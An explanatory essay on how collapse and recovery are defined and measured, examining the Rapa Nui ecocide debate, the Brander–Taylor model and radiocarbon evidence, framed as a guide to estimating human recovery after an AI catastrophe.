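# What contested cases of societal collapse imply about recovery after an AI catastrophe

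## What collapse and recovery mean, and how they are measured

Societal collapse is a rapid and lasting loss of political organisation, population or economic complexity. Archaeologists and historians have applied the term to dozens of past societies, from the Western Roman Empire to farming communities in the American Southwest. Rapa Nui (Easter Island), the cities of the Classic Maya and the Norse settlements in Greenland are among the best known. Specialists dispute the popular accounts of all three, in which each society collapsed because it ruined its own land.

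If people in these cases survived ruining their own surroundings, should we expect people to recover from a disaster caused by AI? An AI catastrophe short of extinction is a disaster with AI as a main cause that kills, impoverishes or disempowers very many people but leaves survivors. It differs from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but can never regain control over their collective future.

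We can argue from past disasters to an AI catastrophe only if those disasters happened, people caused them, and what followed counts as recovery. How far these conditions hold depends partly on definitions, which vary a good deal, and partly on evidence that is less direct than it looks.

### Political, demographic and cultural collapse

Most later writers adopt or argue with the political definition in Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), which describes collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity here means how unequally people share wealth and power and how many distinct social roles they fill, so a society can meet the definition without anyone dying. "Established" means that the society had been at that level, or building towards it, for more than one or two generations. Tainter therefore excludes the Carolingian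 Empire of early medieval Europe as a failed attempt at empire building. "Rapid" means within a few decades, and anything slower or milder counts as decline.

The geographer Jared Diamond gave population much more weight. In *Collapse*, Diamond (2005) defines the term as a drastic fall in human population, complexity, or both, over a wide area and for a long time. In *Introducing Collapse*, Middleton (2017) traces this emphasis on population to Diamond's background in biology, where the word describes what happens to animal populations. Middleton adds that archaeologists seldom use the word that way, except in special cases such as the native populations that declined under European colonialism.

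A state can collapse while most of its population survives, as an invented example shows. A king rules a valley of 100,000 people from a walled town, with the help of a few thousand officials, priests and soldiers. The farmers give him a third of their grain. After two bad harvests the granaries are empty, the soldiers desert and someone burns the palace. Twenty years later the town is a ruin and a dozen local chiefs share the valley. Political collapse is complete, but the population has fallen by only a tenth. Most of the remaining 90,000 people plant the same fields and speak the same language as before, and no longer pay tax. An archaeologist would find clear evidence of a catastrophe in the palace, but might struggle to tell from the farmhouses when anything had changed.

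Most of the combinations have occurred in history. The Black Death killed a large share of medieval Europe's people, but Europe's states survived. In China, the Western Zhou kingdom fell in 771 BC and regional states fought each other for centuries, yet Tainter notes that Confucius and the rival schools of classical Chinese philosophy date from this period. Mycenaean Greece, a group of palace-centred states, lost both its government and most of its people. The number of occupied settlements fell from 320 in the thirteenth century BC to 130 in the twelfth and 40 in the eleventh, and estimates of the population decline range from 75 to 90 percent.

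Cultural collapse, the end of a whole tradition of language, belief and custom, is harder to find. Following the archaeologists George Cowgill and Norman Yoffee, Middleton distinguishes the state, the society and the civilisation around them. Mesopotamian empires rose and fell for more than two thousand years, but scribes kept writing the region's cuneiform script, possibly into the third century AD. On this view, particular Maya and Roman governments collapsed, but their civilisations did not, and their cultures changed at a different pace from their governments.

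Who suffers depends on the kind of collapse. According to Middleton, many archaeologists agree that the fall of a state hit the elite hardest and peasant farmers least. But the breakup of a state can also bring fighting, worse harvests and less trade, which affect everyone.

Several researchers have tried to define collapse more strictly. In *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse*, Cumming and Peterson (2017) ask investigators to specify the system and then show that it lost the actors and connections that defined it, that this happened within about a generation (25 years for people), that the losses were large, and that the effects lasted longer than a generation. They recommend a numerical threshold for the losses, such as a fall of 80 percent. Specifying the system helps because people who pick different ones can see why they disagree.

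It does not settle whether a collapse is bad, though. Steel, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change*, point out that a worldwide switch to renewable energy by 2050 would meet all of these criteria, because oil companies, refineries and tanker fleets would disappear quickly and permanently. They raise a similar objection to Tainter's definition, which equates collapse with lost complexity. The Byzantine Empire sharply reduced its government in the seventh century, yet by Tainter's own account this rejuvenated it. They instead define collapse as a pervasive and hard-to-reverse loss of a society's capacity to meet its people's basic needs. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo, in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, argue for the change more bluntly, with the example that the break-up of the colonial empires in the twentieth century was a political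 collapse that most people would celebrate.

Unmet basic needs are surely the right thing to worry about in a future disaster, but they are among the hardest things to detect in the ground. Excavators can tell to within a few years when kings stopped putting up dated monuments, while hunger among farmers leaves much less evidence. So the evidence tends to be best for political collapse, which mattered least to most people.

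### What counts as recovery

Recovery is the return of a named quantity, such as population, state organisation or industrial capacity, to a stated earlier level. The word alone leaves at least four things unspecified: what recovers, to what level, where and for whom.

The Egyptian Old Kingdom shows how much the length of a recovery depends on what is measured. Its central government fell in 2181 BC, by Tainter's dating. A new dynasty began to restore order and unity in 2131 BC, but the provinces kept some of their independence until about 1870 BC. Recovery therefore took fifty years if it is measured to the start of that restoration, and about three hundred years if it is measured to the end of provincial independence.

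The level matters as much, because a population growing at a steady rate r needs ln(N₀/N₁)/r years to grow from N₁ people back to N₀. At half a percent a year, the invented valley regains its missing tenth in about 21 years. If it had lost half its people, it would need about 139 years, assuming the land could still feed them all.

The choice of region can reverse a judgment about whether a society collapsed or recovered. Between the seventh and tenth centuries AD, the irrigated plain of southern Mesopotamia failed, and by the eleventh or twelfth century its occupied area had shrunk to about six percent of what it had been 500 years earlier. Nomads held most of it until modern times. Western Asia as a whole did not stay empty, so a historian who studies the larger region will report a milder event.

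Writers most often skip the choice of whose collapse or recovery to measure. Some lists of collapses include Detroit, whose population fell from nearly two million in the 1950s to 714,000. Middleton objects that those people moved away and were not wiped out by a disaster. A count of residents doesn't distinguish people who left from people who died, and those who left may be better off. In the valley, the royal family never recovered from the palace fire, but the farmers may have recovered within a couple of harvests.

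In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe the state of the world after a disaster by three questions: whether humans are alive, whether they keep enough organisational and technical capacity for a meaningful future, and whether they have real influence over the direction of their civilisation. A large and healthy population could permanently lack that influence. Sienicki and Sienicki do not require recovery to restore today's institutions or technologies. They also warn against treating a delay as permanent, since a society that has not recovered by a given date may still recover later.

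In Sienicki and Sienicki's arithmetic, the chance of an AI catastrophe that ends in extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment is p(1 − Q), where p is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI and Q is the probability that people avoid all three outcomes once it has happened. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate Q. Past collapses can't help us estimate p, but they may help with Q, mainly with the chances of survival and rebuilding, and less with whether people could take back control from machines.

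Resilience is the ability to absorb a shock and keep or regain population and basic functions, possibly in a changed form. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) adopts an existing definition of societal resilience as the ability of groups or communities to cope with "external stresses and disturbances", and applies it to shocks from advanced AI. The word "external" is awkward for a self-inflicted shock, meaning severe damage to a society caused mainly by its own actions, intended or not. Such a shock may come from the same institutions that would have to cope with it.

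Resilience can also be defined too loosely. If any changed form of society counts as resilient, then so does every society with survivors, and no evidence could disprove the claim. The claim can be tested only if researchers specify which functions people kept or regained, and how soon.

### Diamond's five factors and the revisionist reply

Diamond's *Collapse* compares societies that fell with others that lasted to find what made the difference. *American Scientist*'s review lists the five factors in Diamond's framework: the damage a society does to its environment, climate change, hostile neighbours, reliance on friendly trading partners, and the society's response to its environmental problems. Any of the first four may or may not matter in a given case, but Diamond claims that the response always does. Grist's reviewer takes this to be the point of the subtitle, *How Societies Choose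 to Fail or Succeed*.

The ecocide account holds that a society collapsed because it destroyed the environment it lived on. Diamond's more careful general thesis is that many societies could withstand the damage they did while the weather was good, but collapsed when it worsened. Suppose a place has a carrying capacity of 100,000, meaning the largest population it can feed with a given technology and climate, and 70,000 people live there. Either soil erosion or drought alone could remove food for 20,000 people and still leave enough for everyone. Together they would leave food for only 60,000, and 10,000 people would have none.

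If a society would have survived either the erosion it caused or a drought alone, but not the two together, no measurement of soil or rain can divide the blame between them. Applying the word "mainly" in the definition of a self-inflicted shock therefore requires a judgement about what people could have foreseen or controlled. Much of the disagreement over the famous cases is about this kind of judgement.

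Diamond applies the same reasoning to war. An army may defeat a society that environmental damage had already weakened, so that ecological collapses "often masquerade as military defeats". That may well be true in some cases, but it makes the thesis hard to refute, because nearly every defeated state had some environmental trouble that a later writer can point to. *Collapse* does leave open whether Rome, the best-known example, fell because it weakened or because its enemies grew stronger.

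Specialists in the societies concerned replied. In 2006, Patricia McAnany, who studies the Maya, and Norman Yoffee, a historian and archaeologist of Mesopotamia, organised a conference session on Diamond's books. The session grew into *Questioning Collapse* (2009), which they edited. Its introduction, as Batseba F. (2021) summarises it, argues that resilience is the rule in human history and that collapse, in the sense of the end of a social order and its people, is rare. Political change can be quick, while kinship and belief change slowly.

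These critics also reject the idea that societies choose to fail. It assumes that leaders freely calculate their own advantage, which the critics consider a poor description even of modern Western societies. It also assumes that selfish short-term decisions lead to long-term ruin, though they need not. Colonised peoples in particular had few choices about how to manage their land. The critics also argue that people gained the power to damage the environment on a global scale no earlier than the Industrial Revolution.

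A revisionist account is the claim that a famous collapse did not happen, was not self-inflicted, or was a reorganisation that people survived. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence. For example, a historian can accept that a population crashed while denying that its own actions caused the crash.

Some of the disagreement is about words. McAnany and Yoffee reserve "collapse" for an event so complete that hardly anything qualifies, while Diamond sets a much lower bar, so they could agree on every fact about the invented valley and still disagree about whether it collapsed. The rest of the disagreement is factual and concerns how many people there were, how fast their numbers fell, if they fell at all, and what the climate was doing at the time. None of the three cases has a census that could settle the matter, so researchers have to work from indirect evidence.

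### How researchers estimate past population and rainfall

The most common index of past population is based on radiocarbon dates. Living things take in carbon-14, a weakly radioactive form of carbon. After they die, the amount left in them halves about every 5,730 years, so a laboratory can estimate the age of charcoal or bone from what remains. Because the level of carbon-14 in the air has varied, the laboratory must then convert its estimate to calendar years with a calibration curve, which gives a probability for each possible year. Researchers add up these probabilities for many finds from one region to produce summed radiocarbon dates. John Rick introduced the underlying idea in 1987, and *Demographic dynamics between 5500 and 3500 calBP*, a study of prehistoric central Europe, describes the reasoning: more people left more sites, and more sites yield more dates.

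The calibration curve can create false booms and busts because it has wiggles and flat stretches. *A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation* (Heaton, Al-assam and Bard, 2025) explains that events evenly spaced in real time can look very uneven in radiocarbon years. Summing the spreads of possible dates does not remove the distortion, because it treats each find as independent of the others.

The curve also depends on which samples survive and which ones excavators choose to date. Excavators who want to know when a culture began or ended tend to date the oldest and youngest finds. Older material has had longer to rot, so the curve can rise towards the present even if the population did not grow. Funding also affects the number of dates. *Modifiable reporting unit problems and time series of long-term human activity* contrasts a wealthy project that pays for many dates with a rescue dig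 of a similar site that pays for one or two. Researchers often correct for this by merging dates that are close in time at the same site, but this gives a town the same weight as a hamlet.

Daniel Contreras and John Meadows devised a test of summed radiocarbon dates using the Basin of Mexico, where European diseases cut the population by some 86 percent, from about 1.2 million in 1520 to around 170,000 by 1640. They drew imaginary finds in proportion to the known population, gave each one a simulated radiocarbon date and tried to reconstruct the population from the dates. *Non-parametric calibration of multiple related radiocarbon determinations and their calendar age summarisation* (2021) reports that in such a test the summed curve did not reproduce the known history. The simulated finds had no sampling bias or decay, so real ones would do worse. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence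 that no crash took place.

Heaton and colleagues conclude that archaeologists should replace summed curves with a method that estimates all the dates jointly and looks for points where their rate changes. *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions*, which covers 10,000 years in the central Andes, counts dates to estimate population. It acknowledges that critics have attacked this approach almost as widely as researchers have used it, but keeps it because no other index of population is so readily available across regions and periods. Availability is a fair reason to use date counts for broad trends, but not for dating a crash to a particular century, and better statistics cannot correct for a biased choice of samples.

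Leaf wax is one of the main sources of evidence for past rainfall. Water contains a little deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and in much of the tropics heavy rain contains less of it than light rain. Plants use hydrogen from rainwater to make their leaf wax. Wind and streams carry the wax into lakes, where it settles in the mud layer by layer. Researchers drill a core, date the layers, extract the wax and compare its ratio of deuterium to ordinary hydrogen, R, with that of a standard: δD = (R_sample/R_standard − 1) × 1,000. Where heavy rain contains less deuterium, a higher δD is evidence of a drier climate.

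Farming can distort rainfall estimates based on plant wax. From the same rain, grasses such as maize typically make wax with less deuterium than trees do. If farmers replace a forest with maize, the estimates shift towards wetter conditions even if rainfall has not changed, and a drought in the same years may look milder than it was. Researchers can partly correct for this because maize and many tropical grasses also differ from trees in their carbon isotopes. The error still matters because it arises in the cases where researchers disagree about whether drought or land clearing was responsible.

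Ancient genomes provide separate evidence of population size. Geneticists extract DNA from a tooth or a dense piece of bone and compare the two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. In a small population, the parents are likely to share a recent ancestor, so the two copies match over long stretches. Reshuffling shortens these stretches each generation, so their lengths show roughly how long ago the shared ancestors lived. Geneticists use the matching stretches to estimate the effective population size, Nₑ, which is the size of an idealised population with the same genetic diversity as the real one. In such a population, any two gene copies have a 1/(2Nₑ) chance of coming from the same copy one generation earlier. A bottleneck is a sharp fall in population that leaves a mark in the genes of later generations.

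Effective size follows population trends, but it can differ greatly from a head count. Suppose a community has 500 adult women and 500 adult men, and all the women but only 50 of the men have children. The standard formula, 4 × men × women/(men + women), counts only parents and gives an effective size of about 182. A change in marriage customs could therefore look like a population crash even if nobody died. Genetic data can also miss a real crash. A population that drops to an effective size of 1,500 loses only one part in 3,000 of its genetic diversity per generation, so a crash followed by recovery within a few generations may leave very little genetic trace.

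## Rapa Nui: the ecocide account and its model

Rapa Nui is an island of 164 square kilometres in the south-eastern Pacific. Apart from one islet, its nearest neighbour is Pitcairn, about 2,100 kilometres away. *Human Settlement and Landscape Anthropization of Remote Oceanic Islands* (Rull 2023) estimates that Polynesian settlers reached Rapa Nui between 800 and 1200. Dutch sailors who landed in 1722 found perhaps 3,000 people, hundreds of giant stone statues and hardly any trees. Diamond's *Collapse* calls the island "the clearest example of a society that destroyed itself", and the ecocide account is famous largely because of this case.

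### The story as its defenders tell it

Diamond told the story in a 2004 essay for The New York Review of Books. Polynesians arrived around 900 with crops, chickens and stowaway rats. They found a subtropical forest dominated by a giant palm, a relative of the Chilean wine palm. At least 25 species of seabird nested there. Dolphins supplied more than a third of the bones in the earliest rubbish heaps. Because dolphins live well offshore, Diamond infers that people harpooned them from large canoes built from the island's tall trees.

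The population grew to about 15,000 and divided into some eleven clans, whose chiefs competed by putting up statues of their ancestors. Nearly 900 statues survive, many of them unfinished or abandoned on the way from the quarry. To test one way of moving them, the archaeologist Jo Anne Van Tilburg had islanders drag a statue on a wooden sled over wooden rails. She found that fifty to seventy people could move an average twelve-ton statue nine miles in a week. The method needs a lot of timber and rope, and on this account both came from the forest, which people were also burning as fuel and clearing for gardens.

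Clearing peaked around 1400 and was almost complete by the 1600s. Without large canoes, people stopped catching dolphins and tuna by 1500. Rain and wind eroded the bare soil, and harvests fell. The last statues went up around 1620. About 1680 military leaders overthrew the chiefs, and the clans began pulling down each other's statues. Famine, civil war and cannibalism followed, and many people moved into caves for safety.

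The evidence is much better for the earlier part of this story than for its end. Pollen, charcoal and animal bones leave little doubt that the forest and most wild foods disappeared. The dates of 1620 and 1680 and many of the reports of cannibalism depend on oral tradition. Katherine Routledge recorded much of it on the island in 1914 and 1915, decades after slave raids and smallpox had cut the population to 111. Dutch visitors in 1722 described the island as "exceedingly fruitful" and reported no obvious signs of war, although they stayed only a day.

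The peak of 15,000 is also uncertain. The archaeologist Terry Hunt calls such figures little more than speculation. *Rethinking Easter Island's ecological catastrophe* (Hunt, 2007) puts the maximum at perhaps 3,000 to 4,000, close to the number of people the Dutch found. Specialists still dispute whether the population fell at all before Europeans came.

### The Brander–Taylor model

Two economists turned the story into a pair of equations. Brander and Taylor (1998), in *The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, treat people as predators and the island's forest and soil, taken together, as their prey. The stock of forest and soil changes by its natural regrowth minus the harvest:

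dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K) − abLS

The population grows or shrinks according to how much of the harvest each person eats:

dL/dt = L(n + fabS)

One unit of time is ten years. The paper uses the Greek letters α, β and φ for a, b and f, and writes n as a birth rate minus a death rate.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S | Stock of forest and soil | 12,000 units at settlement |
| L | Number of people, all of whom work | 40 at settlement |
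| K | Largest stock the island can hold | 12,000 units |
| r | Growth rate of the stock when it is small | 0.04 per decade |
| a | Harvest per full-time worker, for each unit of stock | 0.00001 per decade |
| b | Share of all labour that goes into the harvest | 0.4 |
| n | Growth rate of the population if it harvests nothing | −0.1 per decade |
| f | Rise in the population's growth rate per unit eaten per person | 4 |

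K is a carrying capacity for trees and soil, not for people. How many people the island can feed comes out of the equations.

The harvest is abLS because L people spend a share b of their time harvesting, and each unit of labor yields aS, which rises with the stock S. They spend the rest of their time on tools, houses and statues. Brander and Taylor assume that b stays the same however scarce food becomes, and that nobody owns the forest, so nobody gains by leaving a tree standing for later.

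At settlement, each person harvests 0.00001 × 0.4 × 12,000 = 0.048 units per decade. A person needs 0.025 units (0.1/4) for births to balance deaths. With almost twice that amount, the population grows by 4 × 0.048 − 0.1 = 0.092, or about nine percent per decade.

The steady state is the point at which neither quantity changes. The population stops changing when n + fabS = 0, so

S = −n/(fab) = 0.1/(4 × 0.00001 × 0.4) = 6,250.

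The stock stops changing when regrowth equals harvest, that is, when r(1 − S/K) = abL, so

L = (r/ab)(1 − S/K) = 10,000 × (1 − 6,250/12,000) ≈ 4,792.

The island can therefore support about 4,800 people indefinitely, with a little over half of its original forest and soil remaining. A faster-growing forest would support more people but leave the same amount of both, because the population would grow until each person was again eating 0.025 units.

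### Why slow growth leads to overshoot

The simulated population rises past 4,792 to about 10,000 some 900 years after settlement, then falls. The settlers inherit a forest that has had some 37,000 years to fill the island, so they can live off it long after they start harvesting more than grows back. Their numbers keep rising as long as the forest stock is above 6,250, even when harvest exceeds regrowth.

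When the population peaks at 10,000, the stock has just fallen to 6,250. People then harvest 0.00001 × 0.4 × 10,000 × 6,250 = 250 units per decade, but only about 120 grow back. As the stock keeps falling, each person's harvest drops below 0.025 units per decade and the population declines. If the population stayed at 10,000, it would harvest four percent of the stock each decade. The forest can never grow faster than that, so people would eventually use it all up.

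If the forest grows at 35 percent per decade instead of four, ten thousand people still take four percent of the stock each decade, and it settles at about 10,600 units, not far below its original level. As the population grows, the stock adjusts quickly to each new total, so food per person declines gradually and population growth slows before the overshoot becomes large. In Brander and Taylor's simulation, the population peaks at 42,245 and settles at 41,927, a fall of less than one percent. The population overshoots at any forest growth rate below 71 percent per decade, but at 15 or 20 percent the overshoot would already be too small for archaeologists to notice.

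Brander and Taylor argue that Rapa Nui crashed, while the main islands of Polynesia did not, because its palms grew much more slowly. The coconut and the Fiji fan palm, common elsewhere in Polynesia, bear fruit after seven to ten years but cannot grow on Rapa Nui. The Chilean wine palm, which Brander and Taylor took to be the island's own species, takes 40 to 60 years. They admit that turning these ages into growth rates for a whole landscape is "very rough". The model may also explain why people settled and later abandoned a dozen other Polynesian islands, nearly all of them small. If an island's K is below 6,250, even an untouched forest can't feed the settlers well enough for them to replace themselves, and they die out.

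From any starting point with some people and some forest, the model's population and forest spiral in towards the steady state, so the collapse is not permanent. Near that state, a cycle lasts about 1,480 years, and each swing is roughly a fifth the size of the one before. Climbing from a low point to the next high point would therefore take more than seven centuries. Recovery is this slow because the population has to wait for the forest to regrow.

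### How well the model fits the island

Brander and Taylor started the simulation around AD 400, then a common estimate of the settlement date. The simulated stock reaches its lowest point around 1500, about when they date the first obsidian weapons. The simulated population is about 3,800 in 1722 and 3,400 in 1774, while visitors estimated about 3,000 and 2,000. Brander and Taylor call this tentative support, which seems right, because they chose several of the model's values for their plausibility and there are few population figures to check the result against.

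The model's close match with the island's history depends on the settlement date, which has since been revised. Hunt argues for about 1200, mainly because of eight radiocarbon dates from the lowest layer with human remains at Anakena beach, and also because the oldest reliable signs of burning and erosion elsewhere are no earlier. If 40 people land in 1200 and their numbers grow by at most 9.2 percent per decade, the population is below 4,900 and still rising when the Dutch arrive in 1722, and the model's crash comes centuries later. The late date doesn't refute the mechanism, since a faster-growing population could still overshoot a slow-growing forest, and Hunt thinks early growth of three percent a year is realistic for colonists on an empty island. But the model would need new parameter values to match the island's history closely again.

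The palm's extinction is a harder problem for the model. The regrowth term rS(1 − S/K) is positive whenever any stock is left, so the simulated forest always begins to recover once there are fewer people, but something on Rapa Nui must have kept the real palms from growing back. Taylor (2010), in *Innis Lecture*, argued that an environmental crisis requires an ecosystem with a tipping point, and the 1998 equations have none.

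### Who destroyed the forest?

Hunt's answer is the Polynesian rat, a small climbing species that eats seeds and nests in treetops. Some of the best evidence comes from Hawaii. On the ʻEwa Plain of Oʻahu, the native forest declined steeply between about 900 and 1100. Rat bones there date from around 900, but local fires and settlement began only around 1250. Off Molokaʻi, the rat-free islet of Huelo has a dense stand of young and old palms, while the islet of Mokapu, which has rats, has a few old palms and a single young one. After conservation workers removed the rats from an island in New Zealand, the number of palm seedlings in the study plots rose from 25 after one year to 348 after three.

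On Rapa Nui, Hunt found tooth marks on every ancient palm nut in the local museum. Diamond reports the same about all the nuts anyone has recovered, so the two sides agree that rats ate the nuts but disagree about whether they ate enough to matter.

Hunt and his colleague Carl Lipo tried to settle this with an ecological model. In *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui* (2025), they find that the introduced rats could have reached 11.2 million within 47 years, and that losing 95 percent of their seeds would have been enough to stop the palms from regenerating. According to Archaeology Magazine's *Invasive Rats May Have Contributed to Deforestation of Rapa Nui* (2025), the simulation starts from a single pair of rats, and about 15 million palms stood on the island before people came.

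The growth rate is believable, because going from two rats to 11.2 million in 47 years takes one doubling about every two years, and rats with unlimited food can double in 47 days. The final number is more doubtful, because it implies about 265 rats per acre. In 2007, Hunt estimated 1.9 to 3.1 million rats from densities measured on Kure Atoll, which averaged 45 per acre and never exceeded 75. Rapa Nui had far more food than Kure, so its density could have been higher, but 265 per acre is more than three times the highest density recorded on Kure.

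The 95 percent threshold also depends on what happens to the nuts that rats don't eat. A palm can live for up to 500 years and needs only one surviving offspring to replace itself. If it dropped just 100 nuts a year from the age of 70 and rats ate 95 of them, more than 2,000 would escape over its lifetime. Rats could still stop regeneration if they also ate most of the seedlings, as they do in New Zealand, or if very few seedlings survive for other reasons.

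Bones from Anakena are harder to interpret. Hunt and Lipo report that rat remains there fell by 93 percent over time, which contradicts the idea that islanders turned to rats once other food ran out. Diamond had called rats the only wild food that stayed as available as before. This decline would be expected if rats multiplied on palm nuts and then starved as the palms died out, but they would also have starved if farmers had cut the palms down.

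The evidence that farmers destroyed the forest is mostly charcoal. In soils on the Poike peninsula, at the island's eastern end, Mieth and Bork found burnt palm remains from about 1280 onwards, in the same places as traces of cultivation. They concluded that fire destroyed the palms there over perhaps 200 years. Daniel Mann and colleagues dated severe erosion across the island to between 1200 and 1650, and found a large influx of charcoal in a lake core from about the time the erosion began. The botanist Catherine Orliac examined nearly 33,000 charred plant fragments and found that people burned wood from a range of forest trees until about 1650, when they switched to grasses and other soft plants.

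Rats alone could not have done this, or not so fast, because they eat nuts and seedlings but don't kill grown palms. If every palm lived for 500 years, the forest in 1200 had equal numbers of palms of every age, and rats ate every nut from then on, 44 percent of the palms would still be standing in 1480. Real palms often die younger, so the true share would be lower. But a peninsula that lost its whole forest within 200 years almost certainly lost it to people with fire. The Hawaiian comparison is weaker here than it looks, because the palms that vanished from the ʻEwa Plain belong to a faster-growing group and may well have died out sooner once they stopped reproducing.

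SourceWatch's *Easter Island (parable) arguments*, a wiki page that collects objections to the rat hypothesis, adds that Mieth and Bork found palms starting to regrow in one burned area, and that other Polynesian islands had rats and kept their forests. Hunt explains that on larger islands with more varied wildlife, some forest survives on high ground beyond the rats' usual range, and that many plants in the western Pacific evolved alongside native rodents. The regrowing palms are harder for him to explain, although a few seedlings in one place do not show that a forest would have returned.

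*Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (Lima, Gayo and colleagues, 2020) tested statistically whether the share of palm pollen in a lake core followed human population size, climate, or both. Population, estimated from 244 radiocarbon dates, explained the decline in pollen best, which suggests that demand for farmland drove the clearing. However, the equation has no term for rats, which arrived with people and spread at the same time, so some of the effect attributed to people could be due to rats.

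Better dating could distinguish the two causes. If rats damaged the palms before people burned the forest, palm pollen should decline before charcoal increases, as it does in several Hawaiian cores. Hunt knew of only one Rapa Nui core with counts of both, and there the pollen may have declined first. Dates from such cores can be several hundred years too old, because old carbon washes into the lakes.

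The two sides are now closer than they appear in headlines. Hunt and Lipo attribute the loss of the forest to rats and human clearing together. In an email quoted by SourceWatch, Hunt writes, "Rats ate nuts, people burned forest for agriculture". Lipo explains in Binghamton University's *Rats played major role in Easter Island's deforestation, study reveals* that farmers elsewhere in the Pacific burn a patch of forest, plant it until the nutrients run out, and move on while the trees return. On Rapa Nui, the trees took around 70 years to bear fruit, and rats ate it. In the Brander–Taylor equations, this amounts to a lower r. If rats cut r from 0.04 to 0.01, the steady population falls from 4,792 to about 1,200.

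Lipo would not accept that last step, because the equations treat forest and soil as a single stock, so that people who destroy trees also destroy food. He argues that the islanders grew their food on cleared land and did not need the palms to survive. Fewer trees would then have meant more sweet potatoes, at least until the soil wore out. Farmers responded to poor soil by covering their fields with stones. Diamond's strongest evidence on the other side is the disappearance of dolphins and tuna from the rubbish heaps. Lipo notes that palm trunks are useless as timber for canoes, but the islanders also lost hardwoods that Polynesians elsewhere used for canoes.

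### Harm that nobody noticed

Bahn and Flenley, whose books helped to establish the ecocide account, wrote that whoever felled the last tree "could see that it was the last tree". Hunt told The Independent that the last tree may simply have died. Diamond suggests several reasons why people might have kept felling trees, and gives most weight to conflicts of interest, since a chief who stopped putting up statues would have lost his position. Brander and Taylor doubt that the islanders noticed a problem. They estimate that even at its fastest, deforestation removed no more than five percent of the forest in a typical lifetime of about thirty years. A person who did notice and planted a palm would probably have died before it bore fruit.

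"Self-inflicted" here includes unintended harm, so it covers damage that nobody noticed. The settlers brought the rats, and Hunt points out that the consequences were the same whether the animals were stowaways or a deliberate source of meat. Under the rat hypothesis, the islanders were less reckless, but the loss of the forest was still not an external event like a drought.

What killed the palms affects what the islanders could have done about it. If farmers were the whole cause, a chief who protected one valley would have saved the palms in it. If rats were eating nearly all the nuts, the palms in that valley would have grown old and died with few seedlings to replace them, and nobody on the island could remove millions of rats. By the time the missing seedlings became obvious, it was probably too late for restraint to work. "Choosing to fail" describes that situation poorly, even though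 the settlers' arrival started it.

A self-inflicted shock must also severely damage the society, and losing a forest does not by itself meet that condition. The islanders caused the deforestation on either account. Hunt and Lipo (2009) argue in *Revisiting Rapa Nui (Easter Island) "Ecocide"* that the deforestation and the population collapse were separate events with separate causes, and that the collapse came only after Europeans brought disease and slave raids. If they are right, the islanders damaged their environment but did not cause their own collapse, and evidence about rats or burnt stumps cannot settle whether they did.

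## Rapa Nui: tests of whether the population fell

The ecocide account depends on a very large fall in population before the Dutch landed in 1722. European visitors in the eighteenth century estimated the population at 1,500 to 3,000, or 10 to 20 percent of the supposed peak of 15,000. Popular writing has lately turned against this account, as in Marshall's *What really happened on Easter Island?* (2026). The scientific evidence comes from radiocarbon dates, farmland and ancient DNA. The DNA is good evidence against a fall that large, but none of the tests can exclude a smaller one.

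### Two readings of the radiocarbon dates

Lima and colleagues make the most detailed recent case that the population fell. They summed 244 radiocarbon dates from 95 archaeological sites, after merging dates from the same site that lay within 50 years of each other, and smoothed the resulting curve with a 100-year moving average. They then sampled the curve every 30 years, about one generation, and used its height as a proxy for the population, N. The curve climbs steeply after about 1150 and peaks around 1420. It falls between 1430 and 1550, recovers somewhat, then falls again between 1640 and 1700 and a third time after Europeans arrive.

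To explain the falls, they fitted a logistic model, in which growth slows as the population approaches the carrying capacity K:

Nₜ = Nₜ₋₁ × exp(r(1 − Nₜ₋₁/K))

Here r is the growth rate of a very small population. If N is above K, the expression in brackets is negative and the population shrinks. With a constant K, the model accounted for 61 percent of the variation in the curve between 1130 and 1760. When Lima and colleagues let K vary with palm pollen or with an index of the El Niño climate cycle, the figure rose to 90 percent.

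They conclude that the climate became drier when the population was already close to the most the island could support, so a modest loss of food caused a large fall in population. They treat deforestation as a result of the demand for fields, not as a cause of collapse in itself. Although they believe the population crashed, their explanation is quite different from Diamond's.

The improvement from 61 to 90 percent is less impressive than it looks, because if K is constant, a population that starts small can rise to a plateau but can't fall. Palm pollen declined over these centuries while the climate index rose, so either one allows K to shrink, and almost any other series with a steady trend would probably have done about as well. The climate index also tracks the island's rainfall poorly. Between 1961 and 2015 its correlation with annual rainfall was −0.34, so it accounts for about 12 percent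 of the variation from year to year.

The falls may not be real. DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021) argue in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* that the calibration curve produced them. The curve for the southern hemisphere is steep between about 1375 and 1500 and then flattens. Lima and colleagues scaled each date's probabilities to add up to one, which creates spikes in the summed probabilities wherever the curve is steep. A spike in the fifteenth century, followed by a drop, could therefore appear even if the population was growing steadily.

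DiNapoli and colleagues also object to the sample. About 15 of the 95 sites are one settlement, at Anakena, so the step that should have merged its dates did not work properly. Some 70 dates come from ceremonial platforms, although Lima and colleagues themselves dismiss such dates as evidence about ritual rather than population. The later fall, from 1640 to 1700, is also weak evidence because it covers only two of the 30-year steps and is shorter than the 100-year window of the moving average.

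For their own test, DiNapoli and colleagues kept 201 dates from 47 locations, all from houses or places where people produced food. They wrote four versions of the logistic model. In one, K is constant, and in the other three it depends on palm cover, on climate, or on both. For each version they drew 250,000 sets of parameter values at random, calculated the population history each set implied, and simulated the radiocarbon dates excavators would have found. They kept the 1,000 sets whose summed dates came closest to the real ones. The simulated dates pass through the same calibration curve as the real ones, so its wiggles distort both in the same way.

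All four versions fit equally well, and none of them shows a collapse before 1722. The estimated effects of palm cover and climate are close to zero, with ranges that include both harm and benefit. With the median values for the simplest version, the population starts at 6 percent of carrying capacity in 1150, passes half around 1500 and reaches about 86 percent by 1722, so the Dutch would have arrived when it was near its peak.

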